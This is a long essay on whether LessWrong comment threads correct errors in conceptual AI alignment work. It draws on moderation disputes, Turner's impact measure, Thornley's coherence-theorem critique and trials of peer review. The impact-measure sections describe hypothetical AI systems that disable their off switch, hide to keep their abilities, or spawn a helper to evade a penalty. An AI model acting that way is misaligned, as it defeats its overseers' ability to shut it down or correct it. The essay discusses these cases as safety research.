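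Davis's central claim is that questions are for readers as much as for the author. A comment pointing out an error helps everyone who might have believed it, even if the author never replies and the post's main conclusion survives. This benefit to readers affects how the five-to-one estimate should be weighed. Checking a claim is usually easier than producing one, so questions will normally take less effort than answers, and Davis sees nothing wrong with that. An honest author gains from a question that exposes a real flaw. Readers can downvote silly questions, and they tend to give thorough answers more karma than questions.

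The estimate also can't distinguish an attack from the best criticism an author gets, because both can have a high ratio. Somebody could ask about the second program in one minute, and Ines might need two weeks to repair her definition. The ratio would be thousands to one, but those would be the most useful two weeks of her project.

Davis argues that Habryka misrepresented Achmiz's view of the duty to reply. Later the same day in 2020, Achmiz explained that he didn't mean authors must reply personally. Someone else could answer or link to an answer, or the author could address the point in later work. In 2023 he wrote that people who thought a comment of his was bad should "by all means downvote and ignore" it. He still held that good questions need answers, and that readers may rightly think less of an author who habitually leaves them unanswered.

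Davis adds that nobody can forbid readers to draw conclusions from silence, because silence is evidence. That is correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on what other authors do. Suppose readers think it equally likely that Ines can or can't answer a question, and that 90% of authors who can't answer stay silent. If only 30% of those who can answer stay silent, her silence raises the chance that she has no answer from 50% to 75%. If 80% of them stay silent, the chance rises only to 53%. A community's respected authors can therefore make silence less damaging by openly leaving questions unanswered.

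Achmiz disputed the comparison with the seminar because the bad questioner in Habryka's story asks things that the speaker can answer easily. He invited readers to look up all his comments that amounted to "Examples?" and count how often anybody promptly supplied some. If authors usually couldn't, the questions had exposed a gap. He didn't report a count himself, and a low one would be hard to interpret, since some authors with good examples may have been too annoyed to give them.

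Davis also doubts that critics should say openly what they suspect. Achmiz once asked an author who had mentioned some awful real cases to cite a few. He may have thought the author was bluffing, but an accusation would have been ruder than the question, and false if the author had examples. Anyone with examples can simply answer the question.

Davis concludes that if moderators protect authors from such questions, weak arguments will stand unchallenged and readers will trust them more than they should. He also argues that the moderators' real aim was to shield the feelings and reputations of insiders. This is speculation about motives, as he partly admits, and the rest of his case doesn't depend on it.

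### What the moderators said to Davis

Vaniver, a moderator who sits on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that he and Habryka did not rank authors' comfort above truth. They thought that harsh questioning had a downside, that Davis and Achmiz gave it zero weight, and that the real disagreement was over how much weight it deserved. Davis answered that the weight wasn't literally zero, but that a community should train people to want criticism and not make excuses for those who find it hard to bear.

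Vaniver granted that taking criticism well is a virtue, but said that being clear and easy to deal with is one too, and that moderators had spent years asking Achmiz to work on it. He also said that if people can freely call others fools, well-known people get so many worthless attacks that they stop reading any of them and miss the few that are right.

His historical example was the Royal Society, the English scientific academy founded in the 1600s. In his reading, its members succeeded partly because they thought hard about how to keep people taking part. Davis had always understood that they succeeded because they tested things and took nobody's word for them. Another reader, relying on original documents read some twenty years earlier, combined the two accounts. Gentlemen of the period might fight a duel if someone doubted their word, so the early scientists agreed that, among themselves,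 asking how someone had done an experiment was a virtue and not an insult. If that is right, they agreed in advance on what an ambiguous question meant, so they didn't have to ask fewer questions to avoid giving offense.

Other commenters thought Davis had blurred two kinds of small criticism. If a sum in a proof starts at 0 when it should start at 1, the author will want to know, even though the proof still works. If somebody says "I need to fill my car with gas" and a friend objects that only the tank needs filling, the friend is being a nuisance. Davis answered that authors have an incentive to confuse the two, because calling an awkward objection a quibble makes it less troubling.

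The most useful suggestion for conceptual alignment work came from Anna Salamon, who runs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong. She supported the moderators' authority but had found Achmiz's presence helpful. She tentatively guessed that he often challenged concepts that were useful to people who could not yet define them. Because he began with what looked like a beginner's question, they offered rough definitions to help him follow, and then had to defend these as if they were finished. If he had opened with a plain challenge, they could have admitted that they didn't know how to build the concept from simpler parts but would keep using it because it worked.

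### Authors' control over their own comments

Davis's practical objection was that authors who disliked Achmiz could already keep him away. *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) introduced these powers. An author with enough karma can:

- delete a comment, with or without a public notice;
- delete a comment and every reply under it without leaving a trace on the page;
- exclude a user from one post, or from all of the author's posts.

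Before authors can remove comments from their posts, they must choose one of three published moderation styles. These range from "Easy Going", where the author removes only spam and trolling, to "Reign of Terror", where the author removes whatever they find annoying or unproductive. If a comment is removed, the software sends a copy to the person who wrote it.

The team designed the tools with established writers in mind, and one moderator acknowledged that Yudkowsky would republish his work on the site only if he could delete comments. Ines doesn't have the 2,000 karma she would need to use the tools on the front page. By 2026, an author needed only 50 karma to exclude people from a Personal blogpost, but the home page hides such posts by default.

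Wei Dai, the independent researcher who recommends commenting as a way to do research, argued against giving authors this power at all. The power makes them judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased, and tempts them to silence the most effective ones. Dai called the result "localized silencing". The excluded critic says nothing, others become more cautious, and readers can no longer tell whether an author has answered the objections or removed the people who make them.

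Habryka replied that an excluded critic can write a separate post, and that this is more likely to correct the record than a reply buried in a thread. That may be true for someone with a following. If the person who thought of the second program is another newcomer, a separate post would have to attract its own readers, few of whom would have read Ines's theorem.

Another moderator did worry about suppressing criticism but thought the power necessary. He believed one commenter had stolen money from another, and didn't think the victim should need permission to keep the thief away. A public moderation log, which Achmiz had asked for on the day of the announcement, now records deletions and exclusions. It helps people who already suspect that a comment was deleted or a critic excluded, but hardly anyone reading a theorem will think to check it.

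Achmiz preferred an "ignore" button, which would hide his comments from the author but leave them visible to everyone else. The moderator thought this would be like a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another. Achmiz pointed out that comments on LessWrong already split into separate threads, which people can skip. His proposal is better for readers than exclusion because they can still read the objection. But it doesn't address Habryka's worry, since an author who has pressed "ignore" still looks as if they have no answer.

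Davis says eight users had already excluded Achmiz from their posts, and therefore considered the site-wide ban unnecessary. The moderators replied that Achmiz discouraged authors from using this feature by publicly claiming that those who excluded him could only be acting in bad faith. Davis looked up the comments and found them reasonable. They included complaints that the feature lets authors suppress criticism and notes that Achmiz could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of. Davis supports the feature but thinks people must remain free to criticise those who use it.

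### What carries over to a first post

The dispute was mostly about established authors. Raymond Arnold, a moderator, recalled seven complaints about Achmiz from users with at least 2,000 karma and guessed there had been five or more from other users. Most of the authors both sides named had written for the site for years.

The public evidence that Achmiz discouraged authors is mixed, even for prominent ones. Habryka listed the blogger Scott Alexander and the writer Jacob Falkovich among those whom Achmiz discouraged. Alexander told Davis he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no dealings with him, though he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Falkovich wrote in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz turned into a good one when he learned Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Duncan Sabien is a clear case, since he said he kept an essay off LessWrong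 because he couldn't keep Achmiz out of the discussion. Habryka says he would have imposed the ban even if no prominent author had complained.

Neither side counted the newcomers who gave up, but Arnold reported that new users and respected older ones often complained about nitpicking comments that seemed to miss the point. The ban removed only one critic, and Habryka expected little else on the site to change.

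The difference in cost and the ambiguity of short questions do carry over, and both weigh more heavily on a newcomer. Davis tells authors to ignore bad questions, but this advice assumes that they can recognise one and know that they may. Suppose Ines gets these three comments on her first evening:

- "The sum in Lemma 2 should start at 1."
- "Is the switch hardware or software?"
- "Does writing another program count as interfering?"

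The first is a slip that Ines can fix in a minute, the second probably makes no difference to the theorem, and the third invalidates her claim to have made the system safe. She may think all three are quibbles or all three are disasters, whereas an experienced author would spot the third at once. If Ines follows Davis's advice and guesses badly, she will ignore the comment she most needed. If she believes she has to answer everything, she may spend her evening and her three permitted comments on the other two. Readers may then assume she has conceded the third point, when the software has stopped her from replying.

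Answering is usually worth her time, even if it takes five times as long as asking. Suppose a question takes two minutes to ask and ten to answer, and finding the flaw now would save her 40 hours of building on a broken definition. Answering would then save as much time as it takes, on average, if just one question in 240 led her to the flaw. Habryka's argument begins to apply when she gets more questions than she has time to answer. With five hours a week she can answer 30, so if 60 arrive she has to choose among them.

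She can ask the critics to help her choose by replying, "If I can't answer this, which part of the theorem fails?" Someone who only wanted clarification will say that none of it does. Someone with an objection now has to state it, which takes them a minute and may save her hours. Someone who meant to dismiss the post may not come back. The reply also moves some of the work to the critic without accusing anyone. By contrast, people who asked Achmiz what standard he was judging them by ended up arguing about his motives, according to Habryka.

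Critics could save Ines the trouble. A reader who doesn't understand the definition owes her only an honest question. A reader who has already thought of the second program should say so, so that she doesn't have to search for something the critic could have told her in a sentence. This asks for much less effort than people demanded in 2019, and it would not have stopped anyone from posting a good objection.

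Ines owes readers a correction once she knows a claim is wrong, and honesty about what she hasn't worked out. On the first evening, it's enough to reply, "I don't know yet whether Definition 1 covers this." She doesn't have to keep replying indefinitely.

She has to know this for it to help her, and Habryka doubted that another paragraph in the new users' guide would help. He may be right about a guide that people read once, if at all. But the German bargain site mydealz changed how people treated newcomers with a single line above the comment box. LessWrong could use a similar line on first posts to say that the author is new and may leave comments unanswered, and to ask critics to name the claim they doubt. Both the critics and the author would see it just as they were about to write.

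## Whether threads correct errors or reward confident prose

If a reader tells Ines about the second program and she accepts the point, she still has to change her post. Otherwise someone who finds the post a year later may believe the theorem and leave without reading the comments.

### The steps from an error to a correction

For a thread to correct an error, five things have to happen. A competent reader notices the error, says so in a comment, and gets the comment seen. The author or other readers then change their minds, and the author amends the post. Suppose each step succeeds 70% of the time once the one before it has. The figure is invented, and probably generous for a newcomer's post. Of 100 errors, this many would survive each step:

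| Step | Errors still on the way to correction |
|---|---|
| A competent reader notices | 70 |
| The reader says so | 49 |
| The author and others see the comment | 34 |
| The author or readers change their minds | 24 |
| The author amends the post | 17 |

If a post had six errors, its author would correct one on average and would have a one-in-three chance of correcting none. The thread could still be long, friendly and full of good points. Even if readers noticed every error, the share corrected would rise only from 17% to 24%.

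Having more readers mainly makes it more likely that someone notices a flaw. If each competent reader has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one of five readers working independently will spot it 83% of the time. But extra readers can't edit the post, and each may assume that somebody else will write the comment.

Some errors are also easier to correct than others. Suppose half of them are obvious and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half are subtle and pass each step 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, but threads would now correct 31% of all errors instead of 17%. They would correct 59% of the obvious errors and only 3% of the subtle ones.

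A mistaken objection can pass through the same steps, and an author may then "correct" something that was right. Counting corrected errors therefore requires examining the objections as well as counting amended posts.

### Alex Turner's impact measure

Turner, who later proposed hiding LessWrong's scores, was a graduate student when he published *Towards a New Impact Measure* in September 2018. He wanted to stop an AI system from doing great damage while pursuing a badly specified goal. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the system whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could achieve other goals.

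One of Turner's examples is about an off switch. A system estimates a 95% chance that people will shut it down. If it does nothing, it has a 5% chance of remaining able to pursue any other goal, and if it disables the switch, it is certain to remain able. Disabling the switch therefore changes its ability to pursue each goal by 0.95. Turner divides this by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, which is 0.5 in the example, to get a penalty of 1.9. The system's own goal can never be worth more than 1, so it leaves the switch alone.

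Turner confidently announced "a closed-form solution to low impact" in his opening line and claimed that the method met nearly all of his requirements for a good measure. But he also wrote that he had probably missed something, and he listed many flaws and open questions. Readers responded with detailed objections.

Rohin Shah doubted that a system with this penalty could do anything useful. Shah pointed out that a measure giving every action a penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of the listed requirements, but a system using it would never act. Shah suspected that no measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. Turner called this "extremely premature", since one person had worked on the method for two months, and warned that people easily confuse "it can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". Shah then weakened the claim to a challenge that any new proposal should answer.

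In February 2019, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli) tested the method in five small simulated worlds. A system earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 if it caused the damage being tested for. A system that always did nothing would score 0, and one that completed its task safely would score 1, so the test could detect the uselessness Shah was worried about.

They also found that the method becomes useless when λ, the strength of the penalty, is above 1, because the system never finishes. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which removes the system's ability to achieve anything else and so incurs the full penalty. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. With their default λ of 0.67, finishing earns 0.33, so the system goes ahead.

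Turner fully conceded a second objection from Shah. To stop a system from cheating by inflating the reference action's impact, Turner had proposed a prohibitive penalty on any action expected to raise that impact. Shah expected this rule to exclude about half of all actions, and Turner replied, "This is a great point." In their experiments, Turner and colleagues divided the impact penalty by the system's total ability to achieve the other goals if it did nothing, and did not need the rule.

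Victoria Krakovna had developed a rival measure, relative reachability, which penalises a system only for losing options. She asked whether it was wise to penalise gains too, since that might "cripple" a system by pushing it towards worse solutions than safety required. Shah and at least one other reader also found the penalty on gains odd. Turner and colleagues kept it, explaining that if designers penalised only losses, a system that predicted its shutdown could hide in the factory without penalty, because hiding preserves its abilities. They also tested a version that penalised only losses. Their explanation doesn't answer Krakovna's further question of how a system can distinguish a switch that is a supervisor's signal from one that is just an obstacle.

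In her comment, Krakovna called Turner's point of comparison a "stepwise inaction baseline", a term that also appears in the paper. With this baseline, the system makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at every step. Suppose a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If its designers instead compare the world with one in which the robot never acted and the vase broke, the robot can reduce its measured impact by collecting the reward and then smashing the vase. A new comparison at each step removes that incentive.

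Other objections had less effect. Turner's first theorem was that a system can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. In the proof, he argued that if an action makes a good outcome more likely, it must also help any other goal for which that outcome is "high-scoring". A reader objected that "high-scoring" had no clear meaning and that the action might also make a bad outcome more likely. For example, suppose doing nothing scores 0.5 on the other goal, and the action leads half the time to an outcome that scores 1 and half the time to one that scores 0. The good outcome has become more likely, but the average score is still 0.5.

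The reader also repaired the proof by inventing a goal that is worth 1 if the system takes the action and 0 if it does nothing. This works for every action, from moving a finger to seizing a power station, so the theorem doesn't show how large an impact is. That is a more serious problem than the gap in the proof. The page still has the original wording.

Another critic described a system that creates a helper to pursue its goal without restraint, while keeping its own measured abilities almost unchanged. Turner replied that the post already dealt with this through a test that penalises any action that doesn't bring the system closer to its goal than doing nothing would. The critic apologised for missing that section but argued that the test might forbid caution along with cheating, because at a fine enough scale careful behaviour also includes steps that slow the system down. Turner thought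 many such steps would still pass, but called the extent an open question. The critic suggested continuing by Skype or private message. The 2019 definition of the method doesn't include the test.

The easiest correction was to Turner's claim that if a system knew exactly what people wanted, there would be no "large" impacts to complain about. A reader pointed out that people might like some large impacts. Turner agreed and fixed the sentence.

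| Objection | Was Turner persuaded? | Did the post change? | What happened in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may be useless | Partly | No | The tests reward finishing the task |
| The rule on the reference action blocks too much | Yes | No | The experiments do without the rule |
| Gains in ability should not count | No | No | Turner and colleagues explain the choice and test the alternative |
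| The proof of the first theorem is unclear | Unclear | No | – |
| A helper could hide the impact | Partly | No | The definition leaves out the proposed remedy |
| Large impacts can be welcome | Yes | Yes | – |

The thread did much more to improve Turner's next piece of work than to correct the 2018 post. That helps an author who keeps writing, but it is less useful to a reader who finds the post through a search and doesn't know that a later version exists.

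The order of events also doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes in the paper. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was not in Ines's position. His co-authors were his supervisor at a Berkeley research centre and his academic adviser, and four other people had commented on the post in detail before he published it. Any of them could have suggested measuring usefulness. The evidence for Shah's influence is a little more direct. In *Reframing Impact*, a series he began in 2019, Turner thanks Shah for suggesting its "three key properties". In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna credited Shah with the argument that a useful measure can't ignore human values, and said she more or less agreed.

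Turner found one fault by running the method. The version that learned by trial and error looked only one step ahead, so it barely penalized disabling a switch if it could still do so a step later. In the paper's example, with the default settings, disabling the switch now is worth 250, the value of staying on forever, and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1 when it should be 250. Comparing what happens several steps later solves the problem. A toy simulation can thus catch some mistakes in conceptual alignment work, even if it can't show that the idea would be safe in a powerful system.

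Turner himself later criticised the post, writing for the annual review that he had spent much of a year thinking about its "pedagogical mistakes". Another reviewer recommended on balance against including it among the year's best posts, while others said that it had taken the approach further than they had thought possible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the post's method and penalises changes in both directions. It adjusts the strength of the penalty while the system is running, so how strict to be is still an open question.

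### Elliott Thornley and the coherence theorems

Turner's readers were checking a new idea. It is harder for somebody with little standing on the site to correct an idea that its regulars have repeated for years. Thornley (2023) tried to correct one in *There are no coherence theorems*, posted on 20 February. Thornley, a philosopher who has held fellowships at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and the Center for AI Safety, was less established on LessWrong than in philosophy.

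Thornley attacked a claim about expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. AI safety writers had often stated that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be described this way is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that another available strategy beats. If that were right, advanced AI systems would be under pressure to become maximisers, and many arguments about how they would behave start from that assumption. Thornley replied that "there are no such theorems", and that writers would have noticed this if they had tried to say exactly which ones they meant.

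The best-known candidate is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It covers agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent;
- transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers;
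- continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough probability of it can't be outweighed.

If an agent meets all four conditions, there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes that makes it an expected utility maximiser. But the theorem doesn't cover losses, so showing that an agent would suffer for breaking a condition requires a separate argument for each one.

A familiar argument for transitivity describes an agent that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. The agent will pay a cent for each swap, so after three swaps it has the fruit it began with and is three cents poorer.

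Completeness is more difficult. An agent choosing between a job in Paris and a job in Rome might be unable to rank them, even with €100 added to the Paris offer. It still prefers Paris with €100 to Paris without. A trader could offer to swap Paris with €100 for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the €100. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it has lost €100.

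It doesn't have to accept both. It could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After giving up Paris with €100, it would keep Rome rather than take Paris without the money. It still can't rank the two cities, but the trader gets nothing. Whether the agent loses money depends on how it chooses as well as on its preferences.

Defenders of the older claim reply that an agent with no preference between two things has no reason to object to a swap, so a trader can use such swaps to complete a losing cycle. That works against agents that accept every swap they don't mind, but fails against one that follows the rule. A better reply is that once this agent has moved to Rome, it acts as though it preferred Rome to Paris, so an observer may find it hard to tell from a maximiser. One LessWrong commenter argued similarly elsewhere that a system you can't exploit is at least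 as coherent as you are, whatever "quibbles" people raise about the theorems. That may be true, but it is a new claim about how agents look to observers and not the theorem people had been citing.

Some writers had been more careful before 2023. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes agents that break the conditions as "susceptible to losing things". It adds that advanced AI need not obey the conditions, although there would be some pressure to do so. It still presents the arguments as linking incoherence to loss, which is the part Thornley disputed.

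Thornley certainly got a hearing, and the copy of his post on the EA Forum reached 108 points. Thornley also set out the coherence argument in explicit steps, to examine it, in a comment on another discussion. There is no good evidence on whether the wider community's usage changed. A researcher could find out by searching the two sites for passages from the two years before and after the post that mention "coherence theorem", then asking people who don't know the dates to mark which ones claim too much.

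Even if everyone had been persuaded, the error would have been hard to correct completely because it was spread across many posts. If forty posts repeated the claim and one author in ten added a correction, thirty-six posts would still mislead readers. Ines might be one of those readers. If she assumes in her proof that every advanced system has a utility function because "coherence theorems require it", her theorem may cover fewer systems than she thinks, even if her algebra is correct.

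### Why two famous threads can't give a rate

People remember these two threads because many readers took part. More than thirty later posts and comments link to Turner's post. A list of well-known corrections will make forums look better than they are, because it leaves out threads in which nobody noticed the error. Similarly, a list of well-known failures would make them look worse than they are.

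A fair test would draw 100 or 200 posts at random from all the first posts about conceptual alignment work that the moderators approved in, say, one year. Two specialists would read each post without seeing its comments, score or author's name, and write down any errors. The researchers would then read the thread and record whether anyone mentioned each error, whether the author answered, and whether the post changed. They should wait until at least six months after the post was published to check, because specialists can be slow to comment.

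The specialists will miss errors too, but comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and both find 12 of the same ones, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. Together they found 38, so about 12 escaped both. This assumes that they search independently and that all errors are equally hard to find. Since easy errors tend to end up on both lists, the true number is probably higher.

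The result wouldn't be very precise. If authors had corrected 17 out of 100 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. That would still be enough to distinguish a forum where authors correct one error in six from one where they correct most.

### Which styles of argument earn votes

Critics of the sites also say that confident writing wins. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) provides the largest relevant dataset. It covers 25,841 LessWrong posts and 708,807 replies, along with a larger collection from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

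The researchers started with lists of words that express certainty or doubt, and used software to find which of them tend to occur together. They treated the six resulting groups of words and phrases as styles of argument, then compared the scores of comments in which one style dominated. The average LessWrong comment in their data scored 3.53. The last two columns cover the two subject areas closest to alignment, which the researchers label by their most typical words.

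| Style | Typical phrases | All subjects | "AI, humans, intelligence" | "Utility, function, agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | "seemed like", "never felt" | +0.54 | +0.32 | +0.23 |
| Causes and examples | "mainly because", "certain contexts" | +0.09 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Relevance | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Definitions | "defined as", "distinction between" | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
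| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | −0.17 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Induction and probability | "quite possible", "more likely" | −0.37 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Across the whole site, comments in the language of probability scored lower than comments in the language of proof. That fits the charge that threads reward confident prose, and it is awkward for a community that prides itself on thinking in probabilities. But both styles scored below average, and the difference disappears in the two subject areas that matter most here. The only reliable effect in either area is that comments in the language of personal experience score higher, by about a tenth of the average score. This is hard to call a reward for confidence, since the phrases that signal the style include "seemed like". They also include "definitely agree", so part of the effect may come from readers who like agreement.

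The row on definitions matters most for Ines, because a comment about the second program is an argument about her definition. Comments about definitions scored slightly lower than others across the site, but there was no clear difference in the subjects closest to hers. If good objections to definitions don't get voted up in alignment threads, their style is probably not the reason.

On Change My View, readers can also mark a comment that changed their mind, and about 1.35% of comments received this mark. The language of probability raised the chance of a mark by 15%, and the language of proof lowered it by 20%. That is about 156 marks per 10,000 comments in the language of probability, compared with 108 in the language of proof. Yet comments in the language of probability got no extra upvotes there, so upvotes may not show which comments change minds. LessWrong has no such mark, so Na and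 DeDeo could not make the same comparison there.

The study also covered people who had written at least twenty comments on Change My View. Personal stories often persuaded someone, but the writers who succeeded most consistently wrote impersonally and concretely about causes, examples and likelihoods.

None of this measures whether a comment was correct. Word counts are also a crude guide to confidence, since "almost certainly" is counted under probability even though it sounds very sure. The study makes a simple preference for certain-sounding words across LessWrong's AI threads less likely, but it can't rule out that a confident argument as a whole sways readers.

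### Confidence before and after a mistake comes out

Psychologists have tested confidence more directly with witnesses in imaginary trials. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues confirmed that people tend to believe a confident witness over a hesitant one. When a mistake in the testimony came to light, however, witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, so the hesitant witness could end up more credible. People seemed to judge witnesses by whether their confidence matched what they knew.

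No one on a forum has the job of finding mistakes, as a lawyer does in court, so whether sounding confident helps an author on LessWrong depends on how often threads expose errors. Suppose an author with a flawed post gains 10 points of reputation by sounding certain if the flaw stays hidden, and loses 30 if readers find it. Sounding certain then raises the author's reputation on average as long as readers find fewer than a quarter of such flaws. With the invented 70% rates, readers would find 34 flaws in 100, and the author would lose about 4 points on average. If readers found only one flaw in ten, the author would gain 6.

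Bluffing would therefore work best on posts that few people examine. An established author who bluffs in a popular post runs a real risk of being caught, but the risk is very small for an unknown author whose post gets a few upvotes and no substantive reply. That author may then sincerely believe the argument is sound.

LessWrong's users discussed testing this long before language models could write essays. One of them proposed opening a new account, posting a lot of "useless insight-free twaddle" and seeing how much karma it earned, but thought the experiment probably wasn't worth the tester's time or the clutter on the site. One user had suggested that carefully tuned twaddle might do rather well, and another found it disturbing to think about how to tell it from real insight.

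Language models have since made such writing easy to produce, and a few people have in effect tested how readers respond to it, though without keeping records. In early 2026, when the team was changing its rules on AI-written text, one moderator reported having seen posts that were clearly worthless model output reach about 20 karma. That score could come from very few readers, since two strong votes from users with 25,000 karma add 20 points, as much as twenty ordinary votes from beginners. The moderator also didn't say how many such posts went unnoticed. Still, the moderator's account shows that fluent text with little thought behind it can fool some readers, at least for a while.

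The same moderator described a second case that ended better. A user offered a model-written comment as a decent example of its kind. A few others explained what was wrong with it, and the user agreed that it meant less than it had seemed to.

### Clear writing also exposes mistakes

It would be a mistake to conclude that readers should distrust good prose. Writing can be easy to read because the author has made a claim plain enough to check, or because there is nothing in it to get stuck on. Ines could write either of these sentences:

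- "A system is shutdown-safe if it never sends a signal to its own off switch."
- "A truly aligned system will naturally respect human oversight at every level."

Both read smoothly, but readers can test only the first. If one asks about a system that gets another program to send the signal, Ines will have to change her definition. Defenders of the second can dismiss any system that resists oversight as not truly aligned.

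Clear writing mainly raises the chance that somebody notices an error, while a confident tone may make readers slower to accept the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that muddled prose lowers the chance of noticing from 70% to 35%, and a very confident tone lowers the chance that anyone changes their mind from 70% to 50%.

| How Ines writes | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Clear and modest | 17% |
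| Clear and very confident | 12% |
| Muddled and modest | 8% |

On these figures, a clear but overconfident post is easier to correct than a humble one that nobody can follow. Turner's post partly fits this pattern. Several readers struggled with it, and one critic complained that none of the commenters seemed to understand how Turner pictured the method. But Turner had listed the properties a good measure should have and claimed that the method had nearly all of them. Shah used that list to test a deliberately useless measure, a penalty of 1.01 on every action, and found that it would pass almost every item.

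## What assigned review adds to open comments

Rohin Shah had no duty to read Alex Turner's post. If Shah had been busy that month, perhaps nobody would have tested Turner's list of requirements on a useless measure. Assigned review, in which someone agrees to read the whole work and report on it, depends less on luck. Journal referees do this, and so does a friend who promises to go through a draft.

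| | Open thread on LessWrong | Review at a typical journal |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the critic? | Critics pick themselves | An editor |
| Will the author get a reply? | Perhaps | Yes, if the editor sends the work out and reviewers keep their word |
| Is there a deadline? | No, though most replies come early | Yes, usually some weeks, and reviewers often miss it |
| Does the author know who the critic is? | Usually by username | Usually not |
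| Who can read the criticism? | Anyone | The author, the editor and often the other reviewers |
| Must the author revise? | No | Yes, if the editor makes it a condition of publication |
| What does success certify? | Voters wanted more posts like it | An editor and a few reviewers thought it good enough to publish |

These differences affect three of the five steps between an error and its correction. Reviewers have to say what they noticed, authors have to read it, and editors can insist on a change. Assigned review does little to help a reader notice an error or an author accept it. In the earlier invented example, each step succeeded 70% of the time, and authors corrected 17 errors out of 100. If the three steps that review helps with worked 95% of the time and the other two stayed at 70%, authors would correct 42 out of 100. That holds only for work the editor publishes, since authors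 can post rejected papers elsewhere unchanged.

### Three volunteers and the Alignment Forum

In February 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to find out what assigned review would look like on the Alignment Forum. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi (2021) admitted to not knowing how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, Shimi tended to comment on posts close to their own research, or to write down the ideas a post prompted. The three planned to review a range of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually draft guidelines for an official process. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it remained unofficial.

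Several authors volunteered their own work for review. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered five posts for what he called a "come at me bro" review. He explained that much of the writing on the Forum is exploratory and readers rightly tolerate loose ends in it, but that sometimes an author is confident and wants people to try to refute an idea. A post that survives, he said, should then count as more solid. Charlie Steiner offered a post that had never received any feedback. Another author had summarised a published paper and couldn't tell whether readers had said nothing because they disagreed with its method, found it too obvious or had some other reason. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested reviewing the posts with the most karma, because a flaw in a popular post misleads more people. That is a sensible way to protect readers, but it wouldn't get Steiner or Ines any feedback.

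The first review covered Kokotajlo's own *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which asks what AI researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. The reviewers wrote that its relevance seemed to depend mostly on whether anyone could plausibly get that much computing power soon. An organiser of LessWrong's annual review later agreed with Kokotajlo that this was not a fair account of the post.

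Suppose a reader thinks advanced AI will need between one and twenty further tenfold increases in computing power, and gives each number a 5% chance. The reader then comes to think there is a 90% chance that twelve would be enough. The chance of each number up to twelve rises from 5% to 7.5%, so the chance that six or fewer would be enough rises from 30% to 45%. The post can therefore change somebody's forecast even if nobody ever gets a trillion times more computing power. One critic replied that a sceptical reader might move all of the new probability to about twelve, because Kokotajlo had designed the scenarios for that amount. This is a useful disagreement about the argument, but it took a public exchange to reach it, after three people who had agreed to read the post closely had described its main point in a way its author rejected.

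Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, of Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*. The review kept the format of the first, with a summary of the work, the hypotheses it depends on and its relevance to the field. Perret warned that his perspective would probably bias the review, even though Shimi and Collman had approved it.

One reader worried that the project would frighten authors. This reader argued that academic review is usually private for good reasons, and that an author's friends will actually read a review on the Forum. Many people, including some very accomplished ones, already avoided posting because they feared for their reputations. The reader wanted the reviewers to ask permission first and give authors an easy way to decline. One of the reviewers answered that anyone who publishes on an open research forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed to make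 a habit of telling authors beforehand. The reader's proposal seems better for newcomers, because a harsh review might be the only thing many readers ever learn about Ines, while Wentworth's reputation could survive a public failure.

Shimi, Collman and Perret stated that their aim in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* was to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like. The Forum did not later adopt a formal process, and it is unclear why the series ended. Two reviews are too few to show whether such reviews improve the work.

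### Shah's doubts about reviewers

The idea came up again in a later discussion about reviewing alignment work on the two sites. Shah doubted the reviews would be any good, mostly because comments on the sites "don't seem very good at engaging with details".

Shah expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all, whereas the comments Shah usually found useful were about the details. Another participant thought forum discussions say plenty about whether research matters but little about whether it has been done properly. By contrast, Shah thought academic reviewers typically check quickly that a paper is new and addresses a recognised problem, then spend most of their effort on the details.

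Shah also argued that reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors to catch their mistakes. Somebody objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. If an author misses 30% of possible flaws and an equally able reviewer independently misses 30%, only 9% get past both. If the two were trained the same way and have the same blind spots, the figure stays close to 30%. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much.

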